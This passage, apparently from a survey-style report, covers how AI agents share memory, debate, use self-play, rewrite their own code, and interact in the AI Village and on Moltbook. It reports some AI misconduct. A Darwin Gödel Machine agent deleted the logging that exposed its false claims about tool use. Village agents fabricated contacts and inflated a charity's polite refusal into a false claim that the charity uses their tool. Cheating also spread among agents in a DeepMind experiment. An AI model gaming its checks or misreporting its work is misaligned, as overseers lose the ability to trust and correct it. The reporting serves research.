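Wu and colleagues compared private and shared memory on the coding tasks, using Qwen3-32B. The lifetime score was 49.4 with private memories, 48.6 with one common store, 46.9 when agents kept their own records but shared procedures, and 48.0 without memory. They attribute the lower scores with sharing to the agents' different roles, since an agent that tests code might retrieve advice meant for one that plans it. The differences are small and come from one model. Agents that all do the same job might benefit more from a common store.

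Privacy is another reason to keep some memories apart. Two competing bakeries can safely share the mill's date format, but not the discount that one of them gets. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents that serve several people give useful answers, withhold what a person isn't allowed to see, and forget what someone asks them to delete. No tested method did well on all three.

A router is meant to solve the relevance problem by choosing a memory store for each task. In the Meta study described earlier, separate histories helped far more than a single shared one when the tasks were mixed. The router in that study chooses a store from short descriptions, without reading the stored experience, or opens a new one. Routing with a choice of memory types was also cheaper than the single history, because agents no longer received everyone's history. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a full run cost $126 with this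 routing, $456 with the single history and $89 with no memory.

The router sometimes grouped tasks too broadly and sometimes split them too finely. Gemini 3.7 Flash put three poker opponents with different habits into one store in three of its five runs. Claude Opus 4.7 once spread 97 banking enquiries over 86 stores, so almost no enquiry could benefit from another. When the researchers, who knew which task was which, fixed the assignment themselves, the normalised reward rose by a further 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points.

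Philip and colleagues designed the system for many agents working at once, but they tested it on one task at a time, with the same model throughout each run. In effect, they tested a single agent with several memories. Their results show the value of keeping unrelated experience separate, but they did not test what happens when two agents update a store at the same time or when one model reads another's notes.

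### How a false lesson spreads

Suppose an agent at one bakery sees the mill write 04/07 for 4 July and saves the lesson "Flour mills put the day first." The observation is correct for that mill, but the lesson covers all mills. An agent at another bakery, whose mill puts the month first, reads the lesson and enters 07/04 as 7 April. A date such as 07/25 would expose the mistake, since there is no 25th month, but 07/04 is a valid date in either format.

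In a shared memory bank, such a lesson can also appear better supported than it is. If ten agents follow it and none reports a problem, a later review may count ten confirmations, although they all come from one observation. Only agents that reached the same conclusion without reading the lesson should count.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways shared memory fails: information leaks to agents that should not have it, outdated entries keep circulating, contradictions stay unresolved, and the system loses track of where an entry came from. Not knowing an entry's origin makes the other failures harder to repair. If an agent has rewritten the lesson about flour mills in its own words, deleting the original leaves the copy in place.

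Usage statistics may not reveal a bad lesson. One procedure in LLMA-Mem was for agents to create the main code file before discussing the plan. Its record showed 24 successes, 22 failures and 117 views. The system credits a procedure with the outcome of the whole task, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether the advice helped, did harm or made no difference. Huang and Ma's method of deleting one statement and comparing the scores could be used to find out, but it would take many extra runs.

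Errors can also make up a growing share of a bank as the team expands, because agents write some of the same true lessons but may make different mistakes. Suppose each agent in the earlier example also writes two false lessons that no other agent writes. With ten agents, 20 of the bank's 421 lessons are false, or 5%. With 100 agents, 200 of the 1,194 lessons are false, or 17%.

### Filters and what they cost

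One possible filter adds a lesson to shared memory only after two agents have found it independently. In the example, this removes every false lesson. A team of 100 keeps 963 of its 994 true lessons, but a team of ten keeps only 86 of 401. The filter relies on agents making different mistakes, and copies of one model may well make the same ones.

Agents can test a lesson more directly by replaying the task it came from. In *EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent plays a game, a second writes a lesson from the result, and a third maintains the bank of lessons. The first agent then replays the same level with the new lesson in its prompt, and the lesson enters the bank only if the agent passes with a higher score than before. The full system raised four models' success rates in a maze by 3 to 19 percentage points, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from the check.

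Zhao and colleagues' rule at least doubles the amount of play. It also discards any lesson that improves a losing attempt without turning it into a win, a problem that is worst on the hardest levels. A lucky replay can let a useless lesson through. Many kinds of work also don't allow replays. For example, a customer who has already had a reply won't ask again so that the agent can test a lesson.

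*ConsistencyGate* (2026) requires facts to pass a self-consistency check before an agent stores them. With Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced contamination of the memory with false facts by 31.8% on one set of real conversations and 26.6% on another. The check also rejected some useful facts, mainly ones that the conversations had only implied. The test covered an agent's own memory, but the same kind of check could protect a shared memory. It would probably miss an error that the model makes every time.

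*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) measured the drawbacks of strictly filtering the experience that agents share between users. The agents began with empty memories and worked through tasks on websites. When the filter required more successful work before admitting an experience, the shared store grew more slowly, and some agents had no useful guidance when they needed it.

A compromise is to let an agent use its own unconfirmed lessons but keep them out of the common bank. If the lesson about flour mills is too broad, it misleads only one bakery's agent until someone corrects it. But if it is right, the other bakeries can't use it until a second agent finds it independently.

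## Improving through debate, self-play and evolution

Agents that share memory pass on lessons they have already learned. Agents can also try to improve one another directly, by debating an answer, setting each other problems or rewriting the software they run on. Some of these methods improve only the current answer, while others change the system that produces later answers.

Suppose three agents work out what the bakery owes for 12 sacks of flour at £18 each, less a 10% discount. Two get £194.40. The third misses the discount and gets £216, then reads the others' working and corrects itself. The bakery pays the right amount, but the correction exists only in the agents' contexts, so the third agent may miss the discount again in its next session. For the improvement to last, the discussion has to produce something that later sessions can use, such as a note, a new version of the agent's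 code or new weights.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for embodied agents such as robots, applies a similar standard and does not count an ordinary retry as self-improvement.

### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the usual procedure.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The harness shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning. The agent then keeps its answer or revises it.
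3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority's final answer wins.

With three agents and two rounds of discussion, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school maths problems. A majority vote without discussion reached 69.0% and 81.0%.

Three agents that each answer and revise once produce six answers, so comparing them with a single answer is unfair. A fair comparison is with one model that answers six times independently and takes a majority vote among its answers, a method called self-consistency. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that the early debate studies did not control for compute.

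Majority voting can be a strong baseline. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and its errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is right 90% of the time. Gains in practice are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Debate against a vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models. In the debates, three copies of a model each answered a question in three rounds, giving nine answers in total. For voting, the same model answered the question nine times, and a vote decided the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on 100 questions from each of four tests.

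| Test | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the tests, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it lost on common sense. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to reread the others' reasoning in every round.

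*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers one explanation. It treats voting as a debate with zero rounds and models discussion as a martingale, a process in which the expected value of the next step equals the current value. Under this model, an agent is as likely to be talked out of a right answer as into one, so discussion does not raise its average accuracy.

The transcripts that Ferreira and colleagues examined don't quite fit that model, because agents corrected errors more often than they introduced them. In a test with teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed level through five rounds. The agents helped one another a little, but using the same budget to generate more independent answers helped at least as much.

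Mixing models did not change this. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. On average, the debates were 1.04 percentage points less accurate. Giving copies of one model different personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, usually lowered accuracy too.

A faulty harness can also make debate look worse than it is. In this study, some transcripts exceeded the models' context windows without raising an error. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points until the researchers fixed the problem, and then the two were level.

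Debate sometimes beats voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents inferred product attributes that a listing implied but did not state. Two agents debating for five rounds got 87.91% right, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten answers and 85.68% for a single answer. With only two rounds, teams of three to five agents did worse than a pair.

Debate can also be compared with a single agent, which sometimes uses fewer tokens than a vote. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) let a single agent write a longer answer and told it to try several approaches and check its work. On difficult academic questions, a Qwen model scored 66.7% this way with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401 tokens. The instructions differed as well as the answer length, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

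### When dividing the work helps

Debating agents all read the same question. Other groups divide a task into parts, as in the Research feature described earlier, and pass the results along as messages.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M a message written from C. Then

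I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. A summary of an invoice can't reveal more about the amount due than the invoice does, so an ideal reader of the whole invoice would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

Real models are not ideal readers of long contexts, as earlier sections showed, so a summary may bring out a passage they would have overlooked. The inequality also assumes that the single agent has the material the message comes from, so it doesn't apply when another agent searches a source that the single agent never opens.

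Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows accuracy for the single agent and two of the groups, averaged over the models and question sets. In the sequential group, each agent solves one step and passes on the result.

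| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Sequential group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

The groups outperformed the single agent only with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Their advantage may come from the messages between agents, since the limit doesn't count final answers. With larger budgets, the single agent did better on average, although debate often did better for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions.

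When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential group, but at 70% the group was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the group ahead, so a cluttered context alone may not justify using a group.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models, now old, on tasks that involve tools and many steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that never communicate, peers that discuss the task, a lead agent that directs the others, and a hybrid with both a lead and peer discussion. The table gives the single agent's average score and how far the best and worst groups differed from it, as a percentage of that score.

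| Task | One agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% (lead agent) | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% (peers) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% (peers) | −11% |
| Command-line work | 0.344 | +2% (no communication) | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Across all tasks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. The most extreme results depended on whether the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another searched regulatory filings and a third studied a company's operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. In a group with a lead agent, the lead assigned separate workers to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent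 could already see.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task. The table only partly supports this threshold. Groups gained almost nothing on command-line work, where the single agent scored 34%, and the peer group gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%. The researchers' full statistical model also includes the number of tools and other features. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

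The groups and the single agent may not have had equal budgets. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps, but they estimate that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Finding out how much of the 81% gain in finance comes from dividing the work would require testing a single agent with the extra tokens.

### Training models on one another's answers

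Researchers can train models on the text a debate produces, which can make the debate's benefits last. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with several copies of one model and repeats the following cycle.

1. The copies debate a set of questions, and the majority's final answer serves as the label, whether or not it is true.
2. Each copy that gives first answers trains on its own answers that match the label.
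3. Other copies act as critics and train on exchanges that ended with the label.

The update is the ordinary finetuning described earlier, and only the choice of training text differs. If a single model trained repeatedly on its own majority answers, its answers would become more alike until taking a majority vote rarely changed the result and the training text contained nothing new. Separate copies that train on different examples can keep different ways of solving a problem.

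Over five rounds, a group based on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model improved from 58.8% to 66.0% on a set of competition maths problems, while a single model trained on its own output soon stopped improving. The group's improvement lasts after the debate ends because it is stored in the models' weights. But an operator has to store and run several models to get the full benefit.

### Self-play

In self-play, a system generates its own practice problems. One agent sets them and another solves them, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves. *R-Zero* (2025) does this with two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver, without human-written questions or answers.

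The solver attempts each question several times. Let p be the share of attempts that agree with its most common answer. Apart from a penalty for repetitive questions, the challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The challenger earns a reward of 1 for a question on which half of the solver's attempts match the majority answer, and 0.2 for one on which nine out of ten do. This steers the challenger towards questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver earns a reward when its attempt matches the majority answer.

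Both copies learn through GRPO, the training method mentioned earlier. For each attempt, the software computes

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

and makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. When every attempt earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. That is another reason to avoid questions that are too easy.

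A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained on questions written by a partner model, using its own most common answer to each question as the label. It gained about 6.5 points on maths tests and 7.5 on general reasoning. These tests were separate from the training, so what it learned carried over to questions its partner had not written. But as the partner's questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. If the model makes the same mistake in six attempts out of ten, that mistake becomes the label, and training makes it more likely.

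*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this problem by setting its tasks in Python. For example, a model may have to predict what a short program will print, and running the program shows whether the prediction is correct. There is no equivalent test for questions such as whether a supplier's apology is sincere.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve its harness without changing the model's weights. The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which evolves a population of programming agents.

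1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines its failures and changes its own code, for example by adding a better tool for editing files.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks with known tests.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Starting from one simple agent, this method raised the share of problems solved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The evolved harness also helped when the researchers used it with a different model, which suggests that the improvements were not specific to one model.

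The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that lowers the score today may make a later improvement possible. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the best current agent may not produce the best descendants. Testing whether agents are getting better at improving themselves therefore requires comparing their descendants as well as their own scores.

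Some successors pool experience during the search. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), several parent agents produce the next generation together, using what every member of the group has tried. Its best agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for an earlier self-evolving method. This result is evidence that sharing discoveries across branches helps, although the team that designed the method also ran the comparison.

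Others let the improvement procedure itself change. *MetaSkill-Evolve*, for example, updates an agent's skills frequently and the instructions for revising them less often. The survey regards this as a deeper form of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A system meets the survey's criterion for RSI if a change it keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind RSI claims, lists at least 13 papers from September 2026. Many systems that search for better programs under fixed rules would not meet the survey's definition, even if they find very good programs.

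### Testing strategies on recorded searches

Evolutionary search takes a lot of computation because judging a search strategy means running a whole search with it. Google's Dream-RSI is meant to reduce that computation by replaying old searches. It differs from the "dreaming" on Anthropic's platform, which reorganises notes. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as follows.

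1. An agent searches for a solution, such as a faster program. The harness records every attempt in a tree, in which each attempt branches off from the one it built on, and stores its score.
2. A second agent rewrites the search strategy, a small program that decides which branches to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.
3. The harness tests each new strategy on the recorded trees. When the strategy chooses a branch, the harness reveals the stored result and doesn't run anything again.
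4. The strategy with the best replay score directs the next real search, which adds another tree.

The replay score is higher when a strategy finds good results early. Suppose a tree has 100 attempts. On a small budget, a strategy reaches 90% of the best recorded score after 20 attempts, and on a larger budget it reaches 100% after 60. It scores 0.9 × 0.8 for the first 90%, because 80% of the attempts remain unused, plus 0.1 × 0.4 for the last 10%, which totals 0.76. The harness then subtracts a penalty if the strategy ran its attempts one after another instead of in parallel.

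Replay can't show what would have happened on a branch that no search ever tried. The guarantee that a new strategy will match or beat the old one covers only the recorded trees, so the important test is how the new strategy does in the next real search.

Zheng and colleagues ran that test on a standard statistical calculation, the Lasso regularisation path. The control used the same agent and starting strategy but never changed the strategy. They then timed the resulting programs on six datasets not used in the search.

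| Model | Strategy | Agent calls | Average running time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 550 | 3,587 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dream-RSI | 317 | 2,931 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed | 3,200 | 2,517 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Dream-RSI | 1,879 | 2,351 |

Dream-RSI used about 42% fewer calls with both models. The evidence that its programs were better is mixed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its program was slower than the control's on five of the six datasets, and the whole improvement came from the remaining large dataset. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, its program was faster on five of the six.

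In *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Shivam repeats Google's claim that the method needed up to 162 times fewer calls than SimpleTES, an existing system. SimpleTES made 51,200 calls with a different, weaker model. The fixed strategy with Gemini 3.1 Pro already needed 93 times fewer calls than SimpleTES, so replay reduced the calls by a further factor of only 1.7.

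Results on other problems also varied. Dream-RSI beat the fixed strategy on one of three mathematical problems, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third. On four tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, it either reached similar speeds with roughly half the attempts or produced code that ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast. On one of these tasks, turning past searches into written advice made the final result worse. The researchers suggest that the advice narrowed the search.

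In the last experiment, Dream-RSI improved the harness around Claude Opus 4.8. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%, or from 129 to 144 successes in 178 runs (two per task). However, the search chose this harness from as many as 144 candidates by their scores on these same tasks, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Zheng and colleagues report no score for it on unseen tasks. They also left out the fixed-strategy control, because another full search would have cost an estimated $100,000 or more. Without that control, the result shows a better harness for these tasks but doesn't show that replay was responsible.

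Dream-RSI starts each search with the strategy that the previous cycle produced, so changes to the strategy carry over. But the model, the agent that rewrites the strategy and the program that scores the results all stay the same.

### Why the check has to come from outside

The fixed scoring program matters because a search that rewarded only speed in the Lasso task would favour a program that instantly returned zeros. Dream-RSI's evaluator therefore compares each program's results with those of an established solver, using data separate from the timing data, and gives a score of zero if any required check fails. In mathematics, a proof checker similarly rejects a proof unless every step follows from the rules.

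When agents have only one another's judgement to go on, they treat agreement as correctness. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites evidence that debating agents can settle on a wrong answer under social pressure. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents that reviewed their own work in isolation did better overall than agents that debated. R-Zero's labels became less accurate for a similar reason, because the only check on them was whether the solver agreed with itself.

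A group can still catch some errors without outside help. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. But the agents had no way to tell which majorities were wrong, and the mixed teams did worse than a simple vote.

A central reviewer also appears to help, though its judgments are still a model's opinion. Using the tokens in agents' logs, Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in groups without communication and by 4.4 in groups with a lead agent. But the groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate, so the larger figures are a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong result.

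An outside check fails if the agent can change it. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected such claims with special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the false claims went undetected. Keeping the scoring program on a separate machine that agents cannot edit would block that particular trick.

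An agent can score well even on a protected test by fitting its particular cases, so some tasks should stay hidden until the search is over. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* isolates the effect of outside feedback by never giving the control versions of its system the official evaluation. All versions may run their own practice tests, and the final comparison uses layouts that none of them has seen. The bakery could do the same with its invoice agents by showing one group the mill's monthly statements while it revises its code, withholding them from another, and then testing both on invoices from a new supplier.

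## What large groups of agents do when left to interact

The groups in the last section followed procedures people had designed, such as fixed rounds of debate. In other experiments, agents share a chat room or a website and decide for themselves what to do and which messages to act on. They exchange many messages, but it is harder to show that any of them got better at something because of the others.

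### How to tell whether one agent learned from another

Suppose the agents of ten bakeries share a message board and have no instructions about what to post. One agent discovers that the mill charges a deposit for its sacks, which explains why some totals don't add up, and posts this. A second agent reads the post and stops entering the deposit as flour.

To show that the second agent learned from the first, a researcher needs its accuracy on the mill's invoices before the post (the baseline) and again afterwards, in a new session. The logs also have to trace the lesson from the first agent's discovery to the invoices that the second agent got right. Finally, a copy of the second agent should do the same work without the board, since it might have noticed the deposit by itself. Then

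benefit of contact = (after − before, with the board) − (after − before, without it)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 85% with the board and from 60% to 70% without it, contact was worth 15 percentage points.

A sensible reply to the post would show only that the agents are communicating. If they split up the suppliers so that no two agents check the same one, they are also coordinating. Neither behavior shows that any agent will do its own work better next week.

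### The AI Village

Researchers first studied free interaction in simulations. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) includes two of these in a comparison: Generative Agents, which placed 25 agents in a virtual town in 2023, and Project Sid, which had about 1,000 agents in 2024. The town is known for its agents' believable social behaviour, which is different from getting better at a task.

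The AI Village gives agents real computers and real-world goals, such as raising money or selling merchandise. The research group AI Digest has run it every weekday since April 2025, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The agents share a group chat, and each keeps its own notes. The table combines accounts from Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* and Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

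| Period | Agents | Hours a day | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Viewers could advise the agents in the chat |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Staff set goals and helped agents that were stuck |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Staff set goals and added rules after agents sent people false claims |
| 2026 | Over 15, then 27 | 4, then 8 | Staff set goals, sent a few steering messages a week and approved contact with strangers |

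(The project's accounts disagree on whether the chat closed to viewers by early summer 2025 or in August.)

A gaming contest in the Village comes closest to the record described above. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the agents that switched scored higher totals than they would have alone. When the staff reran the contest without sharing, each agent stayed with its first game. The contest therefore provides a comparison, a score, and a visible link between one agent's discovery and another's success. But the agents shared tips about which game to choose, and an agent can score more by switching to an easier game without playing any better. Tekofsky also doesn't give the scores or the number of reruns.

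Mistakes also spread through the same chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents came to believe it was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, recorded its errors as software faults, and led other agents to doubt their own computers.

Tekofsky also mentions that a single agent pursuing a Village goal alone was typically about as effective as the whole group. This is based on only a few trials, and she gives no figures, but if the result holds up, the group added little to what one agent could do.

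The Village's agents became much more capable during 2025, mainly because newer models joined. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8, even though Sonnet had notes from months in the Village. The staff would need a second Sonnet with an empty memory to find out whether those notes helped, but the Village had only one copy of each model in 2025.

Human help also makes the group's achievements hard to interpret. In 2025, with viewers in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. In spring 2026, one of the agents reported in a forum post that a new appeal had raised $65 from two donors (Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), 2026). That was an early count, and by then the agents needed permission to contact strangers, so comparing the two sums is not a fair way to measure the models.

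Kozobarich, who observed the Village from outside, found that the agents rarely used what they wrote for one another. They wrote guides for newcomers but didn't direct newcomers to them, and they rediscovered lessons they had already written down. When a new model arrives, the staff could test the guides by starting two copies, giving the guides to only one, and comparing their first weeks.

### Moltbook and its human operators

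Moltbook is a Reddit-style site for AI agents, which can post, comment and vote while people watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, and in March Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to buy it (*Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The agents use models from several companies and generally run on OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in the Continual-ARC tests. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, count more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

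In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li describes a security flaw that exposed about 17,000 human accounts behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. The flaw also let people post as any agent. In the two weeks of data that Li studied, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments.

Li tried to separate independent agents from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

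variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classifies 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5. Another 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li takes as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people steered only 15% to 20% of active posters to some degree.

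Li's method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at random with probability p each time it wakes, its variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts one in every five times it wakes would score 0.89, in the unclear middle range. It would have to post more than three in every four times to count as autonomous.

The method still gives reason for caution about famous episodes. Li traced six widely shared ones, including claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote those posts, but human authorship has to be ruled out before they can count as evidence of what agents do alone.

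People also influence agents without writing posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an agent's behaviour changes, its owner may have edited one of these files. The public dataset used in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) doesn't include the agents' internal prompts, so researchers who rely on it can't check for such edits.

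### Whether contact changed Moltbook's agents

Li and colleagues tested most directly whether Moltbook's agents adapted to one another. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, their data covered about 290,000 posts by nearly 39,000 active authors. They turned each post into a vector to compare posts by meaning.

Their first experiment tested whether agents adjusted their posts in response to votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether its next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The real votes gave almost the same results as the shuffled ones, so the agents showed no sign of adjusting to votes.

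The second experiment looked at conversation. When an agent commented on a post, the researchers calculated

influence = similarity of its next 20 posts to that post − similarity of its previous 20 posts to it

On average, the influence was about zero, similar to that of randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The random posts serve as a control because a news event could make everyone's posts more alike even if the agents never interacted.

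The Decoder concludes that the agents "never learn from each other", which goes further than the study does. If an agent learned a better way to search files but kept posting about philosophy, these measurements would show no change. A few agents could also have learned a lot without noticeably changing the average. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that votes on Moltbook carry little information, so an agent that ignored them may not have missed anything useful.

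*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents over a month, found that agents did respond to contact. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, converged on the customs of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. The two studies can both be right, since an agent can post more often or adopt a local format without changing the subjects it posts about. But owners pleased with a popular post may also have caused the rise in posting. *Form Without Function* found that posting volume, comment rates and spam shifted when the platform changed its instructions to agents, so many agents can change together without learning from one another. Even if contact did cause the changes in *MoltNet*, they were changes in activity and customs, with no measured improvement at a task.

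### Posts that sound like learning

Some Moltbook agents share instructions for building tools, and others reply that they will use them. Chen and colleagues coded 138 comments from five threads and classified 12%, or about 17, as applying what another agent had shared. One commenter wrote, "Saving this to my local learnings." Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* describes an agent that advised others to build something useful each night while their owners slept. Another replied that it was copying the idea and that its owner had approved.

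A saved file would be evidence that an agent's memory had changed, unlike a comment promising to save one. Language models are trained on many forum threads in which people thank each other for tips and say they will try them, so they can write such replies even if they never act on them. Chen and colleagues therefore claim to have found talk that resembles learning and some signs that agents used earlier posts, but not that the agents gained skills.

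Better evidence of learning may exist outside Moltbook. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers. If an agent learned a useful technique on the site, the effect would appear in that work, which the public posts don't record. A researcher could ask owners for their agents' saved files and results on similar jobs before and after the agents read a tutorial there.

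Shared training creates a further problem because two agents that run the same model may have the same idea on the same day without either having read the other's post. *Form Without Function* attributes the agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone to their models, since these traits persisted when the platform's instructions changed. Running a copy of the model without access to Moltbook would show how often it has the idea on its own.

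Moltbook also had so many comments, about 12 million by 9 February, that some would look striking by chance. If only one in a million looked like a remarkable discovery, people would have 12 of them to share, and few would share the ordinary comments. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing threads at random, or by deciding what they will count before they read any.

### Conventions, cooperation and culture

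Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that conventions can spread between agents. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that groups of agents with no central control settled on conventions that every member adopted. A group could develop a strong bias even when its members had none individually, and a committed minority could replace one convention with another.

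A convention is a norm that works because others follow it, such as driving on the left. An agent that adopts one coordinates better with its own group but does not gain a skill it can use elsewhere, and it may do worse in a group with a different convention.

Cooperation is also easy to mistake for learning. In May 2026 the company Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five simulated worlds with town meetings, a currency and governments. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* reports that order broke down in all but one. *Emergence World* (2026), the paper on the platform, argues that short tasks cannot measure how agents behave over weeks. But even over weeks, agents that behave peacefully from the first day may do so because of their models or instructions. Evidence of learning would be a fall in conflict as the same agents gained experience, and a smaller fall among copies whose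 memories the researchers had wiped.

Agents can accumulate rules without improving their work. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

False claims spread easily too. In the Village, the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool the agents had built, and the agents saved the reply as proof that the tool was useful. The claim grew as they repeated it to promote the tool, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 mathematics agents in which cheating spread through the group while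 some agents tried to counter it.

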